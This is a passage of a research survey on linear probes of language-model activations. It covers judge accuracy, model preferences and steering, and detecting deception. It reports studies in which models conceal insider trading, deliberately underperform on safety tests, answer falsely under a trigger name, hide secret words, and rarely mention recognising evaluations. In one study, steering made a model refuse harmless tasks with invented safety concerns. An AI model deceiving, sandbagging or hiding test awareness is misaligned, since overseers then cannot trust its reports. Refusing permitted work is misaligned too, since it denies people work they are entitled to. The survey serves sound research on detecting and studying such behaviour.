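With 5,000 training examples, supervised probes usually beat the label-free ones on their own datasets. At all three sizes of Gemma 2, the supervised probes also beat judges that Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned on the same examples. They tried full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The fine-tuned judges did badly on text quality but came close to the probes on common sense.

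This is surprising because a model's verdict is itself a linear readout of its final activation, so full fine-tuning could in principle find a readout as good as the probe's and improve the activations as well. The result shows that one pass over 5,000 examples was not enough for these training recipes to match the probe. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes with more labels.

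Later evidence is mixed. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, fine-tuned all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on 3,349 human labels. The model's accuracy on 590 held-out comparisons fell from 70.0% to 65.9%, while a probe trained on the same labels reached 75.3%. The probe applied the model's output matrix at each of the 40 layers to get a provisional verdict, then combined the verdicts using 41 learned parameters, one weight per layer and a constant.

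Much of the loss came from safety comparisons. Without them, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69.0% to 71.5%, but the probe was still more accurate, at 78.1%. Mukherjee and Sitaram did not tune the training settings and do not claim that probes beat fine-tuning in general.

LoRA did better than the probe in their other comparison, which gave each method 256 labels for four judges on three benchmarks. The plain verdict averaged 55.0%, the probe 63.4% and LoRA 72.4%. On safety comparisons, the probe was 7.5 points worse than the plain verdict, and LoRA was 8.6 points better. LoRA therefore did worse than probes with 5,000 labels in one study and better with 256 in another, so the outcome seems to depend more on the task and the training recipe than on the number of labels.

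### When length predicts the label

LLMBar contains pairs in which one answer follows an instruction and the other doesn't. In its adversarial subsets, the wrong answer is designed to look better, for instance by being longer or more polished. Maiya and colleagues trained probes on the ordinary subsets and tested them on the adversarial ones. Both probes and prompting did worse on the adversarial subsets, but for Llama 3.1 70B the probes declined less than prompting on all but one of them. Four smaller models showed much the same pattern.

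Mukherjee and Sitaram ran a much broader test, with 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks. Here, they trained and tested each probe on different parts of the same benchmark. They also measured how well a classifier could predict the human label from the lengths of the answers alone. The accuracies, averaged over the 50 judges, were:

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe on the activations | Probe's lead in points |
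|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% | +22.3 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% | +39.0 |
| RewardBench, easy part | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% | +6.4 |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% | +5.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% | +1.5 |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% | +0.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% | +3.9 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful and harmless answers | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% | −2.7 |

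The two very large leads are on benchmarks where length strongly predicts which text is labeled better. Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend first checking how well length predicts the labels, and reading the activations if it predicts them well. But a probe trained on those labels can also learn the link between length and quality. On RewardBench 2, length alone predicts the better text more accurately than the probe does.

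To separate the two, they removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and formatting, before fitting the probe. On LLMBar, its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels. On a subset balanced for length, the probe still beat the averaged verdict by 68.4% to 48.2%, so perhaps half of its lead on LLMBar is unrelated to length. Removing the surface features left a much smaller advantage over shuffled labels on RewardBench 2, where a smaller probe scored only 8.6 points above its control.

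Even the signal that remains may not be a judgement of quality. The more appealing answer on LLMBar is usually the worse one, so a probe could detect aspects of appeal that the nine features miss, such as tone, and learn to favour the less appealing answer. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 29 points when Mukherjee and Sitaram applied it to RewardBench 2, which supports this reading. Training on several benchmarks together helped, but only by about 3 points on a new benchmark. The earlier LLMBar test is better evidence on this point, because its probes were trained without adversarial pairs and so could not learn this reversal.

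The bias towards long answers is easier to find. Mukherjee and Sitaram identified a direction for length in the judge models' activations, and removing it while the models ran eliminated the bias. But the models' agreement with human raters did not improve, so length bias alone did not explain their wrong verdicts.

In a test of six judges on four benchmarks, telling the judge to ignore length and position raised average accuracy from 56.8% to 61.7%, while a probe given 256 labels reached 68.2%. The probe beat that prompt by 17 points on LLMBar and RewardBench 2 but did slightly worse on Chatbot Arena and JudgeBench. The study took the prompted verdicts directly from the scores of the answer tokens, even for judges that can reason, so it doesn't show how the probe compares with judges that write out their reasoning.

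### Scores for a single answer

Developers often need a score for each answer instead of a comparison, such as when choosing the best of 20 drafts. LLM judges are poor at giving these scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 judges rate answers ten times each. Even the most stable judges gave their usual score only 70% to 80% of the time. Ties were also common. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the better answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in another 42.5%.

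Much of this problem disappears without a probe. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and gives another answer 90% and 10%. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the weighted averages are 8.4 and 8.1. Girrbach and colleagues compared this weighted score with the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether an answer is good, and with a linear probe. Their measure was how often the better answer of a pair scored higher, averaged over ten benchmarks:

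| Judge | Written score, 1 to 10 | Probability of "yes" | Weighted score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

For Phi-4 and Qwen3, one of the methods that use only output probabilities did as well as the probe, and it needed no labels. The probe had a clear advantage only for Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging that no longer followed the other two prompts. The probe was worse at predicting the scores that people or GPT-4 gave to single answers. For Phi-4, the correlation was about 0.47 for the probe and 0.59 for both the written and the weighted score. Girrbach and colleagues think this is partly because they trained the probe to separate good answers from bad ones, which pushes its scores towards the extremes.

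Individual benchmark results should be treated with caution. On JudgeBench, the probes for Phi-4 and Qwen3 scored 0.88 to 0.90, whereas Mukherjee and Sitaram found an average of only 0.55. The judges in the latter study compared two answers at once and included many weaker models, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain a gap this large.

Small datasets are another problem. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 200 RewardBench items, which left about 40 training examples for probes with about 4,000 weights. In three of five models, a single direction found without those labels matched or beat the probe.

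In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) predicted essay grades with a separate probe for each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. One of their models has 1,024 attention heads. Their best probes scored higher than earlier grading systems, but they used the test essays to pick the best head, so they do not claim to have beaten those systems.

### Reward models and preference training

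A reward model is a language model adapted to score answers. Developers replace its output matrix with a single row of weights and train it to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. Its final step is therefore a linear probe on the last activation, but the rest of the network is trained along with the probe.

That last activation may not be the best place to read. In the scalar reward models that Mukherjee and Sitaram examined, scores read from a middle layer had a rank correlation with human labels 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the model's own score did. Some of the difference may come from picking the best layer, but the result is a reason not to assume that the judgement is always most readable in the final layer.

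Training a model on human preferences doesn't always make those preferences easier to read from its activations. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small chat models with six methods of preference training, then fitted linear probes to the difference between the activations for preferred and rejected answers. Two of the methods, KTO and GRPO, made the preferred answers easier to identify. DPO, a widely used method that trains directly on pairs of answers, made them harder to identify in the Llama and Qwen models. Yet the average scores for these two models' own chat answers barely changed, going from 6.33 to 6.45 for Llama and from 7.35 to 7.39 for Qwen. A probe's accuracy at predicting human preferences from a model's activations is therefore a poor guide to how far the model acts on them.

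## Probes for the model's own preferences

A probe can also predict what the model itself prefers. Researchers usually take the labels from the model's choices, because its descriptions of itself may only reflect how developers trained it to respond.

### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed them to each of 23 models in pairs, in both orders, and asked which outcome the model would prefer.

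Because a model doesn't always choose the same way, they treat the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting by maximum likelihood means finding the values of μ and σ that make the observed choices most probable.

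Suppose a model chooses ten times between each pair of three tasks. It chooses writing a story over solving a maths problem 7 times, the maths problem over formatting a table 8 times, and the story over the table 9 times. With the denominator set to 1 for simplicity, these counts separately imply utility differences of 0.52, 0.84 and 1.28. The first two differences add up to 1.37 before rounding, so no set of utilities fits all three counts exactly. Only differences between utilities matter, so the maths problem can have a utility of 0. The maximum-likelihood estimates are then 0.50 for the story and −0.82 for the table.

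| Choice | Observed | Predicted by the fitted utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Story over maths | 7 of 10 | 69% |
| Maths over table | 8 of 10 | 79% |
| Story over table | 9 of 10 | 91% |

Suppose the model picks the story over maths, maths over the table and the table over the story, each 7 times out of 10. The best fit gives all three tasks the same utility, so it predicts 50% for every pair instead of 70%. A good fit is therefore evidence that the choices follow a consistent order. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle. They also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from activations. The larger the model, the closer the probes came to matching the fitted utilities in accounting for its choices.

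Researchers can also get utilities from a model's output without repeated choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model answers with a single token, its choices follow a standard economic model, the conditional logit, in which the scores of the answer tokens act as utilities. The logit margin, which is the difference between two options' scores, is then a difference in utility, and a margin of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% chance of choosing the first option. The margin also includes any bias towards a letter or position, so a researcher would still need to present the options in both orders.

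### A preference vector

Gilg and colleagues gave the choice a consequence, because the model had to complete the task it picked. Their 6,000 tasks came from real chatbot conversations, a set of general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. Their probe, a ridge regression (one with a penalty on large weights), reads the activation from a prompt that contains only one task, so it has to score the task without an alternative to compare it with. For Qwen they moved the probe from the marker that closes the user's message to the last token before the reply, which worked slightly better. The correlations between predicted and fitted utilities were:

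| Model | New tasks | New tasks from a topic left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The probe's weights are called the preference vector. The probe might only detect the kind of task, such as "harmful request", and have learned how much the model tends to like each kind. But a text encoder fitted to the same utilities did worse than the probe for both models, and the gap was wider on topics left out of training. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, found that for Gemma on new topics, a simpler encoder reached a correlation of 0.35 and the probe reached 0.82.

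The earlier report also fitted a probe to activations from the base version of Gemma, which had no chat training. This probe still predicted the chat model's choices on new topics, with a correlation of 0.63. A base model continues text and doesn't have the settled preferences of an assistant, so the probe probably relies partly on a rich description of the task rather than an evaluation of it.

The probe also separated true statements from false ones, although nobody had trained it on truth. The gap was 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, which would mean AUCs of about 0.91 and 0.82 if the scores were normally distributed. The text encoder separated the statements about as well, so this result does not show that models represent truth as a kind of goodness.

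### When the preferences change

A better test is to keep the task the same and change what the model prefers. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with benign ones on the same topics and supplied a reply that carried out each request. They read the probe at the end of the reply, first with no persona and then after a prompt describing a character who enjoys cruelty. These are the average scores for harmful tasks minus those for benign ones:

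| Scored by | Default assistant | "Evil" persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe's ranking flipped, while the encoder's gap shrank by about two thirds but kept its sign. The wording of the conversation could therefore explain some of the probe's shift. The encoder is a reasonable baseline because it can flip in other cases, since a prompt telling the model to lie reversed the encoder's ranking of true and false statements. The probe's ranking flipped cleanly only in Gemma at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both positions, the probe's gap narrowed without changing sign.

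More specific prompts gave more consistent results. When the prompt said "You hate cheese" or "You adore cheese", changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks correlated at 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues also wrote pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence, which said that the character loved or hated something. They ranked 50 tasks by how much the probe's score differed between the two versions. The matching task came first in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both versions mention the subject, so the mention alone cannot explain the difference.

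### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. At layer 23 of Gemma, this moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.01 to about 0.99. The largest change they applied was 6% of the average length of an activation, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose 6% after seeing the results, so the range from 0.01 to 0.99 slightly overstates the effect.

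The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, even though it used pairs on which the model was already undecided. Most of the difference is probably because its probe came from layer 31, whereas the later experiments showed that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26. The probe predicts preferences best at layer 32, where steering works poorly.

The same method moved choices by only 0.06 in Qwen, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, even though Qwen's probe was more accurate. This was a pilot with ten pairs, and it used the probe's own weights. A difference-of-means direction might work better, as it did for truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

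Removing the preference vector from Gemma's activations changed 1% to 2% of its choices, while removing random directions changed 3% to 25%. Gemma can evidently make nearly all the same choices without this direction, presumably because other directions carry the same information. The steering result shows that the vector can control a choice, but it doesn't show that ordinary choices depend on it.

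### Transfer across personas

Gilg and colleagues measured separate utilities for the default assistant and six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil persona. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. If a probe trained on the assistant predicted the assistant's preferences whatever the persona, it would score about −0.15 on the evil persona, but it scored +0.24. Probes beat the corresponding baseline for all 42 pairs of training and test personas.

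Probes transfer only partly between personas. When a probe trained on one persona scored tasks under another, its predictions correlated more strongly with the preferences of the persona it was trained on (0.67) than with those of the active persona (0.43), averaged over pairs that exclude the assistant. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71.

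Results were mixed for personas trained into the weights. A probe trained on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B beat the baseline on eleven versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to have different characters. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, transfer from the default assistant was −0.10, and 0.05 in the other direction. This suggests that a probe from a well-behaved model may not work for auditing one whose preferences have changed in training.

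### Preference or compliance

The vector in the persona results might merely represent how well a task fits the persona prompt. Harmful tasks fit the evil prompt, so their scores would rise under it even if the vector did not represent the model's evaluation of them.

Gilg and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence against the idea that the vector increases compliance with the prompt. Most directly, steering could make the evil persona choose a benign task over a harmful one. Pushing up a compliance vector should have favoured the harmful task wherever they applied it, but the effect depended on which task they steered. Steering also worked when the persona prompt came in an earlier message, with choice probabilities running from 0.10 to 0.90 instead of 0.06 to 0.94. They had trained the probe without any persona prompt, and in Llama it transferred to characters that had no persona prompt.

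They also used prompts that create conflicting preferences, such as one that praises maths and disparages cheese, and then offered the model maths problems about cheese. The prompt doesn't determine which preference should take priority, but the probe's scores still had a correlation of 0.88 with the model's choices.

This is good evidence against the explanation that the vector represents compliance with the persona prompt, but weaker evidence against the idea that it represents how likely the model is to carry out a task, for whatever reason. Strong positive steering raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and negative steering made it refuse harmless ones and invent safety concerns. A vector representing the likelihood of carrying out a task would produce both effects, and would also predict choices and follow changes of persona. However, strong positive steering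 sometimes made the model turn down tasks as beneath it, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Gilg and colleagues accept that instruction following or the prominence of a task could still explain the results.

### What a probe can add to the choices

On factual questions, a probe is better than a prompt if it is right more often. A preference probe can't be more accurate than the model's own choices, because those choices are its labels. It can only improve on a small sample of them by averaging out noise. There isn't much noise to remove, since utilities from repeated runs had a correlation of 0.94 in the earlier report.

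The probe's main advantage is that it needs less computation. The earlier report used about 15 comparisons per task to fit utilities, whereas a trained probe needs one pass through the prompt and no written answer. It can also score an option on its own, which helps when the options are the possible steps in a long piece of work, since nobody could present those to the model in pairs.

But prompting can also take little compute. A researcher could ask the model to rate each task, or read the logit margin between each task and a few reference tasks. A preference probe should have to beat these baselines. Gilg and colleagues mainly use the text encoder as their baseline, which is not a substitute for them.

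### What models say about their preferences

The probe's readout might also differ from the model's description of itself. Even if such differences exist, finding them may not require a probe, and so far the best evidence for them comes from outputs alone.

Mazeika and colleagues estimated how GPT-4o trades off lives in different countries. They fitted the curve U = a·ln N + b to the model's utilities for outcomes involving N people from each country, then found the numbers of people at which outcomes for two countries had equal utility. GPT-4o's choices ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues say the model may deny any such ranking if asked outright, but they don't report how often it does. They also class their forced choices as stated preferences, since the prompt asks what the model would prefer and the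 answer has no consequences.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, directly tested whether models' stated preferences match their decisions in four areas of medical diagnosis. They asked models for the probability of each condition and for a decision, then worked out how bad each kind of error would have to be for those decisions to be the best ones. For example, a model that treats whenever the probability of disease exceeds 20% is acting as if a missed case were four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because the expected harms of the two errors are then equal at 20% (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If the model says that the two errors are equally bad, its description doesn't match its decisions. Many of the models chose fairly consistently but had significant weaknesses in describing the preferences behind their choices, or in adopting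 different ones on request.

Steering also affects ratings and choices differently. In the earlier report on Gemma, steering with the preference vector on a task's tokens shifted the model's choices but had no noticeable effect on its ratings of the task. Steering at the start of the model's reply moved the ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good" in two of three answer formats. Ratings and choices therefore seem to use the same direction at different points in the text, so they could disagree.

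### Comparisons that models decline to make

A probe has a clearer advantage when the model refuses to choose. In *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked models which of two words is "more positive". Models readily compare "happy" with "sad" but often decline to compare nationalities or religions, so the researchers trained a probe on harmless pairs and applied it to the controversial ones.

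The probe uses the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic model related to the formula for utilities. It has the same form as Maiya and colleagues' probe for human judgements, but its input is the difference between the activations at the two words. The training pairs were good and bad actions, pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and larger and smaller numbers. The labels came from the model's own answers for seven of the 13 models and from people for the other six. The probe made 27% fewer errors on harmless pairs than the standard word-association test, which compares each word's similarity to a positive set and a negative set.

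On the controversial pairs, the probe for Mistral-7B ranked European countries above African ones in 66% of comparisons and left-wing ideologies above right-wing ones in 60%. Political bias was the largest on average. The probe responds to what a model has learned. In GPT-J, left-wing ideologies won 71% of comparisons, but only 45% in a version fine-tuned on posts from a far-right message board.

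The size of these biases is hard to interpret because there are no correct answers to check the probe against. Country names from the same region also have similar activations, so almost any direction will give one region somewhat higher scores on average. Tang and colleagues treated every pair as independent when they tested whether each win rate differed from 50%, but the 7,866 pairs of Eastern and Western countries come from only 195 names. A fairer test would compare the probe with random directions. "More positive" is also a judgement about a word's associations, which a model could represent accurately without favouring anyone.

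### Expecting success is not liking

A direction that looks like a preference can also represent something else. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) searched Qwen3-8B for a direction representing "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, which is how likely the current course is to succeed. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. The value axis is the average activation after the word that satisfies the rule minus the average before it, measured in the first paragraph after the player discovered the rule.

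On 25 new rules, the axis separated text before that word from text after it with an AUC above 0.95. It also tracked confidence on competition maths problems, with lower activations along the axis in attempts where the model stopped to correct itself. Steering upwards made these corrections rarer, and steering downwards made them more common.

To see how the axis relates to liking, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The copies chose their word 88% of the time, up from 27% before training. But the word ranked highest on the axis in only 36% of trials, up from 21%, when measured in the model's own answer. When it was measured in the user's list, in tests on ten of the copies, that share barely changed, from 19% to 20%. Steering an option upwards along the axis in the list also did not make the original model more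 likely to pick it.

A second direction, which contrasts paragraphs written after the first +1 with those written before it, behaved more like a preference. The trained word scored higher along this direction in both places, and steering along it increased how often the original model chose an option, from 38% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the value axis could help measure a model's goals without relying on its output. Their results suggest that the second direction would be a better starting point, though they come from one small model and one way of constructing the axes.

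### Whether a model values anything

Gilg and colleagues use "evaluative representation" to mean an internal state that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. They require this state to predict the model's choices, to change when the preference changes, and to alter choices when someone alters the state. Gemma's preference vector meets all three conditions, though a "go ahead" signal might meet them too. Qwen's meets the first two, though it did not reproduce the clean evil-persona flip.

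On many philosophical accounts, a desire is an evaluative representation that drives behaviour, perhaps with some further properties. On these accounts, the results for Gemma are modest evidence that it has something like desires. Consistent choices alone would be much weaker evidence, because a fixed rule such as "refuse harmful requests and prefer short tasks" also produces choices that fit a utility function.

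None of these experiments tests whether anything feels good or bad to a model. According to some theories of consciousness, evaluative representations are necessary but not sufficient for such feelings, and Gilg and colleagues do not claim that models have such feelings.

It is also unclear whose preferences these would be. The same weights produce an assistant that avoids harmful tasks and a character that seeks them out, and one direction partly predicts the preferences of both. Some people picture a single agent behind all the personas. If they are right, probes trained on different personas might all lean towards that agent's preferences. Gilg and colleagues checked whether the probes leaned towards the assistant's preferences, and found that the mathematician persona's preferences fitted the leftover pattern slightly better. They conclude that if anything in the model has interests,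 it is more likely to be a persona than the model as a whole.

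## Models trained or instructed to misreport

When a probe is right and a model's answer is wrong, it is often hard to tell whether the model had the knowledge or the probe learned it from labels. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by taking questions the model can answer and training or instructing it to answer some of them falsely. Since they know both the true answer and the false one, they can check which one the probe's output matches. Safety researchers call a model built to have a particular flaw a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology.

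### Wrong answers for Bob

Mallen and colleagues built 96 "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight open models, with 0.4 to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. Every prompt contained a name. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it was Bob:

| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Is its longitude greater than zero? |
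| Is this city the capital of its region? | Is it the largest city in the region? |
| Is this review positive? | Does it contain any of 2,000 positive words? |
| Is this sum correct? | Does the result match the true sum with its first digit raised by one? |

Bob's answers are often right, so reversing them would not recover the truth.

In the main test, the researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice and applied them to prompts with Bob. They measured the share of the gap recovered:

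share = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is roughly how well the model's answers track the truth for Bob (an average AUC of 0.53), and the ceiling is the same measure for Alice (0.89). The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap, an AUC of about 0.85. Contrast-consistent search recovered 66%.

A harder test is closer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where people can label only the easy cases. Probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's recovered up to 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79. The best method recovered 92% on hemispheres but only 40% on science questions. The definition of "hard" was also rough; for cities, it meant a small population, which poorly predicted how well the models did.

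Probes on middle layers gave better results than probes on late ones, although the last layer still encoded the truth. A last-layer probe trained on correct labels in Bob's own prompts reached an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice. Finding the right direction from Alice's prompts alone is harder, because there the truth matches the answer the model is about to give. Late activations are closer to the output, so a probe trained on them is more likely to pick up that answer instead of the truth, and then to track Bob's answers when the name changes. Mallen and colleagues found that late-layer probes sometimes did this, and their rule for choosing an early layer is meant to avoid it.

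These results are good evidence that a probe can recover the truth when the output is wrong. But the probe is useful only to someone who doesn't know what the trigger is. Anyone who does can do better by changing "Bob" to "Alice" in the prompt, which brings the model back to about the ceiling.

The models also may not be misreporting anything. Several of the datasets contain questions of the form "Does Bob think that…", and "no" may be an accurate answer. Probes trained on Bob's labels predicted Bob's answers on prompts that named Alice, so the models seem to represent both sets of opinions whichever name appears. As with the personas in the preference experiments, the training labels determine whose opinions the probe reads out.

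Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without any examples of them. They recorded the probes' scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions with an unusual pattern of scores. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. However, a text search for "Bob" would achieve 1.0, so the result would mean more if the prompt didn't reveal which answers are untruthful.

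### Secret words

A model can also withhold information without saying anything false. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each copy had one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and had to avoid writing it. Half learned to give clues, and the other half learned to refuse attempts to extract the word.

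A linear probe on the average activation of a reply identified which word a copy of the model was hiding, or that the reply came from the original model, with more than 98% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The probe was this accurate even when the reply was about arithmetic.

Bersia and Gaintseva compared the probe with a vocabulary readout, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output matrix and ranks every token. They applied the readout to the average difference in activations between each fine-tuned copy and the original. The secret word ranked high when the copies gave clues. When copies trained to refuse were refusing or discussing something unrelated, the word sometimes ranked little better than it would with shuffled labels, so the probe was detecting something the vocabulary readout didn't show.

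The probe may be detecting something other than the word. The same copies of the model appeared in its training and test data, and Bersia and Gaintseva point out that it may therefore be partly identifying the copy. Its near-perfect accuracy on arithmetic replies fits this explanation well. They also report that probes transfer between copies that give clues and copies that refuse, which rules out a signature unique to one copy. But copies with the same word also shared training text, so the probe could be detecting traces of that text.

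A probe also needs the secret word among its labels, so it would be of little use for discovering an unknown word. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, does not have this restriction. An oracle trained on the original model named the exact word 93% of the time when the copies were giving clues.

Training an oracle on a copy with a secret made it worse at finding that secret. For clue-giving copies trained only on the game, exact recovery of the secret word fell from 94% to 35%. In the oracle trained on a "leaf" copy, the vocabulary readout ranked "leaf" 8,788th near the last layer, compared with third in the ordinary oracle. A probe at the same layer still identified the secret word from the five options 93% of the time. This may overstate what the oracle represents, because the probe averages activations over the oracle's written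 answer. If the oracle regularly answers "tree" when the word is "leaf", the probe can learn to map "tree" to "leaf".

### Deception probes

Other researchers try to detect deception itself. Much of their work builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research trained on Llama-3.3-70B. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reuses its design on a smaller model. A system prompt tells the model it is either an honest or a deceptive assistant, and the user asks for a fact. The researchers supply the beginning of a true statement, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", and stop before the words that would make it true or false.

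The probe reads only this fragment, which is worded identically in both versions, so any difference in the activations must come from the system prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted that difference to capture an intention to finish the sentence deceptively, but it could also reflect the presence of the word "deceptive". They therefore tested the probe on other material, including cases where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test.

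They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

The choice of threshold can matter even more. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of tool-using AI agents, a probe for falsified work had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of falsified cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. A probe with an AUC close to 1 can therefore still perform poorly at the low false-positive rates that a monitor may need.

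The agents in that study were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the agents' transcripts. The result shows that a linear probe can help one model judge another's text, but not that the agents represented their own answers as false.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to separate deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes' accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for those above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason. The researchers also found 20 to nearly 100 directions per model that encode deception. Because there are so many, some probably reflect differences in wording or style that accompany deception in this dataset.

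### What activations add to the text

A deception probe has to compete with a reader who sees only the conversation, and with asking the model follow-up questions. Parrack and colleagues (2025), among others, combine probing and asking by reading the activations when the model faces a question such as "Was your response deceptive?" Here is how detectors with and without activations compared in three other tests:

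| Test | Without activations | With activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025), many settings | Near chance | Near chance | Little or none |
| Models trained to lie by Cooney and colleagues, balanced accuracy | 0.82, reading the written reasoning | 0.65, best probe | −0.17 |
| July 2026 lie-detection contest, EleutherAI's entries, mean AUC | 0.926 | 0.945 | +0.019 |

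The Liars' Bench results come from Cooney and colleagues' summary. The detector without activations was a classifier that used the probabilities of a model's yes/no answers to unrelated follow-up questions. It did about as badly as the probes in many settings, so access to activations helped little there.

The contest gives the most direct comparison because EleutherAI entered both categories. Its text-only entry used a 9-billion-parameter judge, which first answered the question itself and then checked the claims in the suspect model's reply. Its other entry kept this judge and added the suspect model's yes/no answer when asked whether its reply was honest. That entry used a linear probe only when the transcript contained tool use and the judge found no claims to check. Much of the 0.019 gain may therefore come from asking the model and looking at its output probabilities, which the contest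 counted as access to the model's internals. For one of the six combinations of model and dataset, the entry with this access scored 0.018 lower than the text-only entry.

Text-only judges have a weakness that the averages don't show. EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which a model always gave the same reply, that it didn't know the answer. In half of them, the model had answered the same question correctly five times out of five, so it did know. Three judges still separated the two groups with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. A judge's own ability to answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUC of about 0.82. The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to guess what the other model knew. This works for trivia, but would fail if the other model had learned something the judge hadn't.

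Probes should have an advantage over prompting when a model has been trained or instructed to misreport, but EleutherAI's probes didn't transfer well enough to rely on. Each of the five it tested after the contest did significantly worse than chance on at least one new dataset, scoring deceptive replies lower than honest ones. A user who can't check the answers wouldn't know that the scores were reversed.

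Training on more labels doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune models to answer "Did you lie?" about their own conversations, which made the detectors more flexible than linear probes. Their AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Without any fine-tuning, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about its lies. Some of these conversations contained a strong hint, such as a system prompt threatening to delete a chess program if it played too well. Even so, the result suggests that larger models are much better at recognizing lies when prompted.

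### Recognizing a test without mentioning it

Asking a model afterwards whether it recognized a safety test while responding is less helpful, because the question itself may make the model think about testing. Its written reasoning can also be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

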